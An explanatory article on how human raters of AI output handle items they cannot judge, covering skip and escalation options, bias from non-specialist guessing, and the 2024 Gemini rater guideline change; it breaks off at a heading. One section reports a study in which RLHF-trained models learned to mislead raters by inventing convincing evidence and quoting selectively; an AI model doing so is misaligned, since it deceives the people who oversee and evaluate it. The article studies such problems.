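# When human raters of AI should skip or escalate an item instead of guessing

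## What a rater can do with an item they cannot judge

Companies and researchers who build AI systems rely on people, usually called raters or annotators, to judge how good the systems' answers are. Raters judge one item at a time. An item can be an AI answer, a pair of answers, or a test question with its answer key. The judgement a rater records for an item is called a label.

Raters often get out-of-domain items, which need specialist knowledge they lack. Some protocols let the rater pass on these by skipping the item, marking it unsure or sending it to somebody who knows more. Other protocols require every rater to label every item. Which rule works better depends partly on why the rater cannot judge an item, and the reason is easy to overlook because different difficulties look the same from outside.

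### Where human labels enter AI evaluation

In grading, the rater reads one answer and scores it, often against a rubric. In comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People also use judgement to make an answer key, when one person writes a test question and the answer that will count as correct, and often another checks both. A program can then mark any number of models against the key, so a mistake in the key can affect every model's mark, whereas a mistake in grading affects the record of only one answer.

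In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask AI developers how they created the grading criteria and controlled their quality, who the human graders were, how they graded and how far they agreed. If another AI model did the grading, the standard also covers whether anyone compared it with human graders, so human labels can support automated scores too.

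### The possible responses

A rater facing an item has seven responses to choose from, though few protocols offer them all.

| Response | What the rater does | What the record holds | Who sees the item next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed answer | Judges with the knowledge or checking that the question requires | A label | Other raters if the item needs several labels; otherwise nobody, apart from spot checks |
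| Guess | Picks a label without that knowledge or checking | A label, identical in form | The same people as for an informed answer |
| Partial rating | Judges only the aspects they understand | Labels for those aspects, and perhaps a note on the rest | Often nobody, unless someone reads the notes |
| Unsure mark | Declares doubt, beside a label or instead of one | The doubt, with or without a label | A reviewer, another rater or nobody, depending on the protocol |
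| Skip | Releases the item without judging it | The fact of the skip, sometimes with a reason | Usually another rater from the same pool |
| Flag | Reports that the item itself is defective | The report, and possibly a label too | Whoever maintains the items |
| Escalation, often shown as "needs review" | Sends the item to a named person or queue with more knowledge or authority | The request, and later the decision that settles it (adjudication) | That person or queue |

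An informed answer and a guess look the same once recorded. A guess is one kind of improvised judgement, a label given without the knowledge or checking that the question requires. A rater can also improvise in good faith without thinking of it as guessing, for instance by taking a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. Agreement between raters does not expose the problem, because annotators can agree while applying the same flawed assumption, as *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out.

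Gold items, which have known answers and which managers mix in to check raters, are a better check on guessing, but somebody competent has to prepare the answers first. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) note in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide that grew out of a Bloomberg workshop with more than 30 project managers, that managers may need to limit real-time questions while they use gold items to measure quality. This can keep a rater who is stuck on an item from asking for help.

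In 2024, contractors rating Google's Gemini were told to rate the parts they could judge when a prompt required specialist knowledge. The value of such a partial rating depends on the rating form. If the form has only one overall score, a rater who can judge only the style ends up scoring the whole answer on style.

A rater who is unsure can either label the item and flag the doubt, or decline to label it. Under the guidelines in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, annotators who doubted a label still chose one, but entered a 1 in an "Uncertain" column and wrote a short note. In *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of company statements on modern slavery, annotators could answer "unclear" instead of giving a substantive answer. In early rounds, these answers helped the researchers find confusing cases and improve the instructions.

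A rater can also label an item and flag it. Annotators for *PolERo* (2026), who classified evasive answers in Romanian political interviews, could tag any instance with one of five issue categories, such as insufficient context, or create their own category. Skipping and escalation both move the item to another person, but a skipped item goes to whoever comes next, while an escalated item goes to someone chosen for knowing more or for having the authority to decide.

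### Four reasons for being stuck

When a rater lacks the domain knowledge to judge an item, somebody else could still judge it, so the next step is to find that person.

A rater who lacks only time or evidence could judge the item with ten more minutes, access to a database, or the page that the answer cites. The remedy is to change the rater's working conditions. Bringing in a specialist would add cost and might not help.

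No rater can judge a defective item, such as a question that lacks a premise, a garbled text, or a list of options with no correct one. Somebody has to repair the item or withdraw it.

Specialists can also disagree about the answer to a sound question, and asking one more of them won't settle it. It makes more sense to ask several and keep all their answers, or to leave the question out of a test that accepts only one answer as right.

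Harvey and colleagues developed a related list by asking where bad labels come from. Drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten members of annotation teams, they separate five sources: error (the annotator did not follow the instructions), ambiguity (the instructions do not determine the label), impossibility (the data do not contain enough information), subjectivity, and the identity of the annotator. Each source needs a different fix. Better instructions help with ambiguity but not with impossibility, where the team has to reprocess or remove the data. They also cite managers who took widespread disagreement as rater error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators, and declined to pay them. This would not help if the tasks themselves were ambiguous or impossible.

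None of the five quite fits a conscientious rater who has clear instructions and a sound item but doesn't know enough medicine to judge it. The closest is identity, for which Harvey and colleagues suggest filtering annotators. Filtering removes the rater, when reassigning the one item might have been enough.

A rater may also be unable to judge an item for several reasons at once. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement between raters to the data, the task and the annotator, and stresses that these sources interact. For example, a confusing question will trouble a non-specialist more than a specialist.

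### Four cases

Suppose a schoolteacher is grading an AI answer about which blood thinner a patient with an irregular heartbeat should take. She can tell whether the answer is readable and addresses the question, but not whether the drug is right, and an afternoon of searching would probably only make her guess more elaborate. The item should go to a cardiologist, and skipping it achieves nothing if it just passes to other teachers. She can honestly rate the parts she is able to judge, as long as the record makes clear that nobody has judged the choice of drug.

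Suppose a physicist is checking a test question that asks how long a block takes to slide down a ramp but gives neither the ramp's length nor the friction. She should flag the question, and its author should supply the numbers. Escalating it to a more senior physicist would not help, because she already knows exactly what is wrong. A schoolteacher who is not a physicist might well think she didn't know enough physics to judge the same question, and pass it on as too hard. Recognising a defect often takes domain knowledge, so the items non-specialists skip will include some broken ones that nobody has reported as broken.

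An English solicitor receives a question about whether an employer in Brazil can enforce a particular clause. The project's roster lists her as a lawyer, so software that routes items by profession will treat the question as within her domain. She doesn't know the answer, but she can name the specialist the item needs. If the item then goes to a Brazilian employment lawyer, he might reply that the courts are divided. The obstacle is now disagreement among specialists, which only a competent person could discover. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of disagreements between legal experts, lists normative uncertainty and changes in case law among their sources. Because case law changes, a legal answer key can also go out of date.

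Suppose a rater has to confirm that a figure quoted by an AI system appears in a long government report. Finding it would take ten minutes, but the project allows three. The item is sound and doesn't need a specialist. Skipping it wouldn't help, because the next rater would also have only three minutes.

### What a single skip button hides

If these four people have only a "Skip" button, they leave four identical records. Label Studio's *Skipping tasks*, a help page for an open-source annotation tool, explains that a skipped item leaves the rater's queue and is shown to another annotator. A column headed "Cancelled" shows which items raters have skipped, and an item that everyone skips stays incomplete. This suits a mixed pool, where another rater may know some cardiology, but it doesn't fix the ramp question or give anyone more than three minutes. In the paid version, according to HumanSignal's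 *Skipping tasks*, managers can disallow skipping for a whole project or a single item, and then there is no record even that a rater wanted to skip.

Users also disagree about what the button means. In *Prevent deleted tasks from resyncing on next S3 sync*, a thread on Label Studio's community forum, one user wanted annotators' skips to mark data for possible review. The reply was that the button is for ignoring tasks, including those with incorrect data. In *Skip Functionality*, a thread on the support forum of the annotation tool Prodigy, Cheyanne complained that when annotators had questions about tricky cases and used the tool's "ignore" action, they never saw the items again. Someone replied proposing a flag for such cases.

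Some skips happen for none of the four reasons. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes an annotator who could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game and was advised to skip it because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. Deliberate skips also need to be distinguished from accidents. The developers of *SHADE* (2024), an annotation tool for the vocabulary of a fantasy game, stored "skipped" separately from "completed" so that a deliberate skip would not look like a reloaded page.

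Asking raters why they skipped an item recovers some of the lost information. On the annotation platform Encord, comments on skipped tasks let other users see why a colleague skipped (Babuschkin, 2024, *Release Notes 23.01.2024*). Kaya Tasks' help page, *What is the Skip Task feature?*, describes a stricter version that requires a reason and allows at most five skips a day. But the grounds for skipping listed there all concern instructions or mismatched labels, not lack of knowledge. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of AI models in Urdu, kept flags separate from answers but used a single "unsure / skip" option for failed searches, tied options and missing specialist context.

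### Skip rates in a 2020 study

*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example, with numbers, of a task in which annotators could skip any prompt they found unusable, for any reason. The annotators wrote training examples for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, and did not grade AI answers. Given a premise from Wikipedia, they wrote new sentences that were true, false or undecided in light of it. Nineteen professionals in the United States took part, about ten on each of five versions of the task.

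Skip rates were lowest, at about 2.5%, in a version called EditOther, in which annotators edited a ready-made similar sentence. They were highest, at about 10%, in Contrast, in which each new sentence had to be true, or false, of one premise but not of a second, similar premise.

According to Bowman and colleagues, the skipped prompts were generally either strings that their software had cut up wrongly or premises in inaccessible technical language. The first is a defect in the item and the second is a gap in the annotator's knowledge, but annotators used the same skip for both, so the published rates don't separate them. The fourfold gap also isn't good evidence about what the annotators knew, because a skip rate depends at least as much on the task design as on the people. The premises came from essentially the same distribution in both versions, but annotators could complete a Contrast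 prompt only if both premises were comprehensible and sufficiently different, so more prompts failed.

### What published papers state about their raters

Readers of published research often cannot tell who judged what. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated raters' expertise for about 78% of the roughly 1,600 tasks where it could matter. The share across all tasks is 86.5%, but that includes tasks coded as needing no specialist knowledge, which make up about 40% of the total. The 78% figure is rough, because two people who independently coded expertise in a smaller sample agreed only 52% of the time.

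Papers reported other details less often. They made their guidelines available in usable form for 34.1% of tasks, rising from about 20% in 2018–2021 to about 40% in 2022–2025, and reported training for 18.7%. For about 76% of tasks, they described no way of resolving disagreements, though this figure somewhat overstates the gap because it includes tasks with only one rater per item, where no disagreement can arise. The most common method was a majority vote, used in roughly 13% of tasks, which gives the cardiologist and the schoolteacher one vote each. A designated expert resolved disagreements in 56 tasks, about 2%.

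Studies that use raters to evaluate model output reported less about their annotation practices than studies that build datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their keyword search may favour papers that emphasise annotation, so the true reporting rates could be even lower. They also do not assume that a practice was absent because a paper did not mention it. None of their 26 categories covers whether raters could skip an item, so the survey cannot show how common that option is.

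## How guesses by non-specialists distort labels

A majority vote, the commonest way of settling disagreements in the papers that Kunilovskaya and colleagues surveyed, works well when raters' mistakes are scattered. The argument for letting raters pass on an item is that the mistakes non-specialists make on specialist items often aren't scattered. It has four premises:

1. Non-specialists make more mistakes than specialists on items that need specialist knowledge.
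2. Their mistakes lean one way: they accept wrong answers much more often than they reject right ones.
3. Adding raters does not cancel mistakes that lean one way.
4. A label that began as a guess looks like any other label, so nobody can find it later and take it out.

If this is true, a project that forces raters to answer gets scores that are too high, and the error can't be seen in its data. How often non-specialists err, and in which direction, varies by task and has to be measured.

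When projects give specialist items to non-specialists, it is usually because of practical constraints. Seven of the ten practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that cost and time kept them from using expert annotators regularly.

### Random guesses and guesses from cues

A rater who knows nothing about an item and decides by coin toss accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. If raters do this on a fifth of all items, the scores of two AI systems both move towards 50% and the gap between them shrinks by a fifth, but the better system still scores higher on average. The guesses make the comparison less precise, and rating more items can make up for this.

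Raters' guesses aren't purely random, because someone who can't tell whether an answer about blood thinners is correct can still tell that it is fluent, long, confident and full of references. These cues are useful when judging human writers, since a person who writes clearly and at length about blood thinners has usually learned something about them. But a language model can write fluently about almost anything, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that it is right. A rater who relies on fluency will accept most of what the model writes, including most of its mistakes.

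Missed omissions bias labels in the same direction. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal AI systems, includes an experiment with 16 undergraduates, half of them law majors. The students read the facts of a real civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The law majors mentioned 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as key, and the others mentioned 68.1%, in descriptions of similar length. The students didn't grade AI answers, but a person who doesn't know which facts matter is badly placed to notice that an answer has left one out, since nothing in the text points to the gap.

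### What a majority vote does to a shared lean

As an illustration, suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. Each rater independently accepts a right answer with probability 0.9 and a wrong but fluent one with probability 0.7.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and one non-specialist rates each answer. If these raters accept 90% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones, they accept 54 correct answers and 28 wrong ones. The project then reports that 82% of the answers are correct, when the true figure is 60%.

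Now three raters judge each item and the majority decides. If each rater accepts an answer with probability *p*, at least two of the three accept it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For a right answer (*p* = 0.9) this is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, and for a wrong one (*p* = 0.7) it is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. The majority therefore accepts 58.3 right answers and 31.4 wrong ones, and the project reports about 90%.

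| Raters per item | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Reported as correct | Labels that match the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54 | 28 | 82% | 66% |
| Majority of three | 58.3 | 31.4 | 90% | 67% |
| Majority of five | 59.5 | 33.5 | 93% | 66% |
| Majority of a very large number | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60% |

The project has paid for three times as many ratings, but its estimate has gone from 22 to 30 points too high. The share of correct labels hardly changes, because the vote corrects about four labels but makes about three others wrong. This can happen even if the raters don't copy each other.

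A majority vote reduces errors on items that most raters would get right and increases them on items that most would get wrong. If raters accepted wrong answers with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7, a majority of three would accept only 21.6% of them. Adding raters can therefore help even when their mistakes are lopsided. For example, if each rater accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, voting reduces both kinds of error.

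Errors like these can also reverse a ranking, which coin tosses can't do on average. Suppose a second system gets 70 answers out of 100 right, but its wrong answers are clumsy and raters accept only 20% of them. With one rater per item, this better system scores 69% (63 right answers and 6 wrong ones accepted), while the worse system scores 82%. Taking the majority vote of three raters widens the gap from 13 points to more than 18.

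Someone who knew the two acceptance rates could calculate the true share from the reported one. The reported share equals 0.7 plus 0.2 times the true share, so a reported 82% implies a true 60%. But estimating those rates requires gold items, and the correction multiplies any error in the reported share by five.

### Why agreement proves little

In the worked example, two raters give the same label to 72% of the items. All three accept about 57 of the 100 answers, and about 14 of those 57 are wrong. If a manager kept only the unanimous labels, thinking they were safe, nearly a quarter of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

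Many researchers report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what they would reach by chance. Here kappa would be only about 0.07, a warning sign, because two raters who each accept 82% of all items agree on about 70% of them by chance alone.

Raters can gree closely even when they are guessing. Suppose half of the answers are fluent and half are clumsy, and raters accept 95% of the fluent ones and 5% of the clumsy ones, whether or not they are correct. Two raters would then agree on 90.5% of items, with a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would consider very good. If fluency is unrelated to correctness, half of the labels are wrong. High agreement is evidence that raters are responding to the same feature of the answers, but that feature may be style.

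### Tone, length and citations

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how the tone of AI answers affected the labels people gave them. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers recruited online marked whether each answer contained a factual error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully labelled 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rate. The comparison leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

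| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were the most accurate according to the crowdworkers' labels but the least accurate according to the researchers'. Crowdworkers reported errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones.

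This is good evidence that labeling errors lean in one direction and that tone affects how far, but it is weaker evidence about specialists. The researchers knew their own hypothesis, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Most items also didn't need specialist knowledge, so much of the gap probably comes from crowdworkers who could have checked a fact and didn't. Crowdworkers reported errors about as often in answers full of technical terms (4.4%) as in answers written as if for a child (5.1%), so not every cue mattered.

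In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers paired with the wrong prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions asked them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and that it influences each separate judgement.

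*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) reports an experiment that tested length against factual accuracy. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in twelve ways. The answers were correct, contained factual errors of varying gravity, or were in poor English, and each type had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Then 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country did the same for a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, with every version starting at about 1000.

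Crowdworkers gave the long answers with several major factual errors a rating of 1025 and the short correct ones 970. The graduates gave them 892 and 1029, respectively. By the Elo formula, crowdworkers would prefer the flawed answer in about 58% of direct comparisons, and graduates would prefer the correct one in about 69%.

The major errors weren't subtle. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress, which people can doubt without medical training. Wu and Aji chose questions that the general public could handle, and the graduates they call experts had no special training in the subjects. The graduates' advantage must have come from something like care or reading skill, so this experiment, too, is better evidence for the lean than for the value of specialist knowledge.

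Citations can also act as a cue. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of AI systems that search the web, users preferred answers with more citations. According to *SciArena* (2025), a study of AI answers to questions about scientific literature, Search Arena's users did so whether or not the citations supported the claims next to them. SciArena's own users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly placed. Length also swayed them less, with a coefficient of 0.141 for its effect on preference, against 0.33 in Search Arena and 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, a general-purpose platform. People who compare answers about scientific literature probably know more about it than the average web user, so these results fit the idea that knowledge makes raters less susceptible to cues. But the questions and answers also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

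In a specialist field, a chatbot's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10 on each. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or more in 31.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and required a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence scores. On ten cases that tested a 2018 change in the law and related developments, accuracy was only 50% to 70%. John and colleagues suspect that the chatbots relied on the many judgments from before the change. A lay rater who searched online to check an answer based on the old rule might well find the same rule and accept the answer.

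### When developers train a model on raters' approval

The lean can also grow as a model is trained. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. If raters approve of wrong answers that look right, RLHF rewards the model for giving answers that look right, even when they are wrong.

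Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, 35 online workers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the right answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model also gave an argument for its choice. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

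After RLHF, raters approved of more outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models got hardly any better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose as follows:

| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model built from general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
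| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In both reading experiments, acceptance of wrong answers rose above 50%, the point beyond which a majority vote makes errors more likely. The 0.7 in the worked example is therefore plausible. These rates are averages over many questions, though, so a majority would still have caught the mistake on some of them. Counting mistakes in both directions, raters in the first reading experiment were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than chance.

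The raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being lazy. The trained model's outputs were harder to judge. On the reading task, it invented more convincing evidence, picked supporting quotations selectively and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on writing simple tests, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

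These raters could read English and write Python, so they mainly lacked time. Wen and colleagues used small models and didn't compare the raters with specialists. Raters who also lacked the relevant knowledge would presumably do no better, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Specialists and laypeople on the same answers

The most direct comparisons come from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four practising physicians judged the accuracy of AI answers to 150 questions from an online health service. They put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and the rest in a low-accuracy group. In three experiments, 300 laypeople then saw a selection from both groups, as well as answers written by doctors. They found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and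 said they were likely to follow the advice.

In one of the three experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. This makes a pass option less useful, since people who feel sure have no reason to use it.

The study doesn't report how often laypeople accept wrong answers. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe" rather than wrong. Specialists were biased too, rating AI answers higher when they didn't know who had written them.

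*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and smaller comparison. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers, one each from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from a public forum. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models and scored ChatGPT highest on accuracy, completeness and urgency. The laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them.

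A project that used only the laypeople would have concluded that the three models were about equally good. But the two groups used different scales: physicians rated medical accuracy and potential harm, while laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice. Afolabi and colleagues themselves describe the groups as generally aligned. The answers also contained few serious mistakes, and physicians reported an invented fact in fewer than 1% of their ratings, so the study can't show how often laypeople would miss one.

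The direction of the error is clearer for emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of the 21 aspects of empathic communication tested. Random errors would have raised ratings about as often as they lowered them. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers replace a complex judgement with a simpler one about how a message feels.

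There is less direct evidence in law and programming. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who go to court without a lawyer are the least able to notice a legal error, and that realistic-looking invented cases make the error more credible to them. The argument is plausible but has no experiment behind it. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which participants preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

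### Where the argument is weaker

Many items don't need a specialist. Hosking and colleagues measured how much crowdworkers agreed on ten kinds of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers scored 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request, but only 0.64 on factual errors, which take effort to check. Anyone can see whether an answer addresses the question, and crowdworkers and researchers both found fault with the relevance of 14.6% of the cautious answers.

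In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. So a few careful readers can set the reference answers when they have all the evidence in front of them. For items like these, non-specialists are not more likely to err, and adding raters makes the labels more accurate.

Some questions are about the users themselves. If a project wants to know whether patients find an explanation clear, patients are the authority and a cardiologist would be guessing. Expert and user judgements can differ. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, ChatGPT answers that physicians scored higher for accuracy and completeness tended to get lower scores from laypeople for ease of understanding. Both groups can be right, but a project distorts its labels if it reports one kind of judgement as the other.

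Specialists may also be less reliable than the argument assumes. *DeepFact* (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI research reports. Each had published as first author on the subject, proposed the research questions and picked the three reports they felt most confident about. They knew that their full pay depended on hidden test claims, but they were right on only 60.8% of those claims. Specialists also wrote Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, and its answer key contained wrong answers.

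This weakens the premise that non-specialists do worse, because it leaves less room for a gap. But nobody gave the same claims to non-specialists, so the size of the gap is unknown. The researchers had deliberately sampled important and risky claims, and the specialists had limited time. Specialists did better when measured against each other in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where ten physicians graded answers to the same 200 questions. A single physician's agreement with the rest had a kappa of 0.709. That is substantial agreement, but an item sent to one specialist still won't always get the label another would give.

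Another objection is that laypeople's errors may not lean one way. If laypeople disagree widely, their errors may be scattered, and averaging would remove them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI systems, found low agreement among lay raters, at 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on three qualities of the replies. Experts reached 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, on a somewhat different measure.

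Agreement coefficients of this sort can also be low when raters share a lean. If everyone gives nearly the same generous rating to everything, little variation is left to agree about. The raters in the worked example share a strong lean, and their kappa is 0.07. To tell scattered errors from a shared lean, a project has to compare lay labels with trustworthy ones and count the mistakes in each direction.

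### Aids for non-specialist raters

Weak raters are assumed to make more errors, so a better response might be to help them, starting by giving them sources. Sources don't always help. Wen and colleagues' raters had the whole passage but only three minutes to use it, and the model quoted from it selectively. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were allowed to use a search engine. Sources help people who have the time and inclination to read them, so a project that supplies them should probably also extend the time limit.

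Rubrics can help if they contain the knowledge that raters lack. Wu and Aji tried one without it, replacing the single choice between two answers with separate choices on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, crowdworkers still rated short answers with several major errors (955) about as highly as short correct ones (963). They were asked about accuracy but given no way to judge it. If a cardiologist wrote down the three things that a safe answer must mention, a schoolteacher could check for them, and the item would no longer be outside her domain. However, any mistakes in the cardiologist's list would affect every label.

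Instructions can also produce errors in a consistent direction. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students and crowdworkers who labelled opinions in text, and reported systematic misreadings of the guidelines. It concluded that interface design alone could not remove every source of error.

Another aid is to show raters the correct answer after some items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a task in which workers drew boxes around objects in images and were then shown the correct boxes next to their own. Such feedback can make clear what a task requires, but it seems less likely to teach raters a specialist subject such as cardiology.

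AI critiques are the most ambitious aid. Wen and colleagues list several versions, including models that point out flaws, debate each other in front of a rater, or write test cases. They credit only one of the studies they cite with testing its method on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here. One reason for caution is that people can rely too much on a model's explanation when it is convincing but wrong, as Si and colleagues found in a 2023 study that Hosking and colleagues cite.

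The AI system that supplies the critique may also respond to cues. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared the preferences of people and four AI judges on answers to scientific questions. The AI judges, which could not look up the citations, had a stronger preference than the people for answers with diverse citations, worth 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points in win rate.

On the German clinical questions, by contrast, the best AI judge agreed with physicians almost as well as another physician did (0.694 against 0.709). However, four of the five models tested for self-preference rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did. A non-specialist who copied the best judge's verdicts might well produce better labels than one who guessed, though it is less clear what the non-specialist would add.

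Giving every rater the same aid also changes how their errors combine. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers who saw a model's suggested labels tended to stay close to them, and the researchers leave open whether specialists would be less influenced. If the suggestions are mostly right, raters make fewer mistakes, and there is less reason to offer a pass option. But when a suggestion is wrong, every rater sees the same wrong label, so a vote among them is less likely to correct it, and their agreement will look better than it did without the aid.

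## Rating only the parts one understands: the Gemini raters

A project can have raters judge only the parts of a specialist item that they understand, instead of helping them judge all of it. In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, had given this instruction to the contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini.

### The change of December 2024

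Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, based on TechCrunch's story, quotes the old and new guidelines. Contractors who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were originally supposed to skip the task. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field.

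Raters could still skip a task for two reasons, which Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* describes most clearly. They could skip it if information was missing, such as the full prompt or the full response, or if it contained harmful content that raters may evaluate only after signing a special consent form. Neither reason covers a lack of knowledge or time. The first may not cover most defective items either. Techzine quotes the phrase "completely missing information", which would not describe a physics question that leaves out one number, while Engadget writes more loosely of a big chunk being missing.

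One contractor objected in internal correspondence that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". This assumes that skipped tasks went to someone better, but the reports do not say whether they did or returned to the same pool.

The contractor is unnamed, and TechCrunch took the two rules from internal documents it had seen. But Google did not dispute the wording, and a spokesperson defended it, so the change is well established.

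### Google's reply

Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the statement that Google spokesperson Shira McNamara gave TechCrunch. She said that raters do a wide range of tasks across many Google products and platforms, and that they give valuable feedback on "style, format, and other factors" as well as reviewing content. She said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but in aggregate are a helpful data point for measuring how well Google's systems work.

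Google sent Engadget nearly the same statement. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters would rate only the parts they understood. They could report a formatting problem, for instance, without knowing the subject. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark released that week, which checks whether answers are accurate based on the inputs provided and detailed enough.

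The point about style and format is a good one, because under the old rule a teacher who skipped a cardiology answer also withheld what she did know, such as whether a patient could understand it. But this answers the contractor's objection only if Google keeps her rating of the writing separate from any rating of the medicine.

The point about aggregates is weaker, because averaging removes scattered errors but not a shared bias towards fluent answers. Such a measure can still be useful for comparing two versions of Gemini if raters are equally biased on both. Suppose again that raters accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If a new version raises the true share of right answers from 60% to 70%, the reported share rises from 82% to 84%, which is in the right direction but only a fifth of the true gain. If a new version writes more persuasively, however, raters may accept more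 of its wrong answers, which can raise the score without any gain in accuracy.

McNamara's word "directly" does not rule out indirect effects. If managers choose between versions of a model partly by raters' scores, those scores affect what users get, even if no rating enters the training data. There may be a second indirect route. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a September 2025 WIRED report saying that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. If so, a rater's guess about a drug would become a training example for that system.

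Google has separately stated that it used human preference data in the later stage of training. The statement appears in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures about how it builds its models. Google does not name the people who supplied the data, so the statement neither confirms nor contradicts what McNamara said about the raters.

FACTS Grounding tests whether an answer is faithful to material the model was given, so it doesn't replace the missing specialists. A patient who asks about a drug usually supplies no such material, and somebody still has to know whether the drug is right.

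### One answer on three forms

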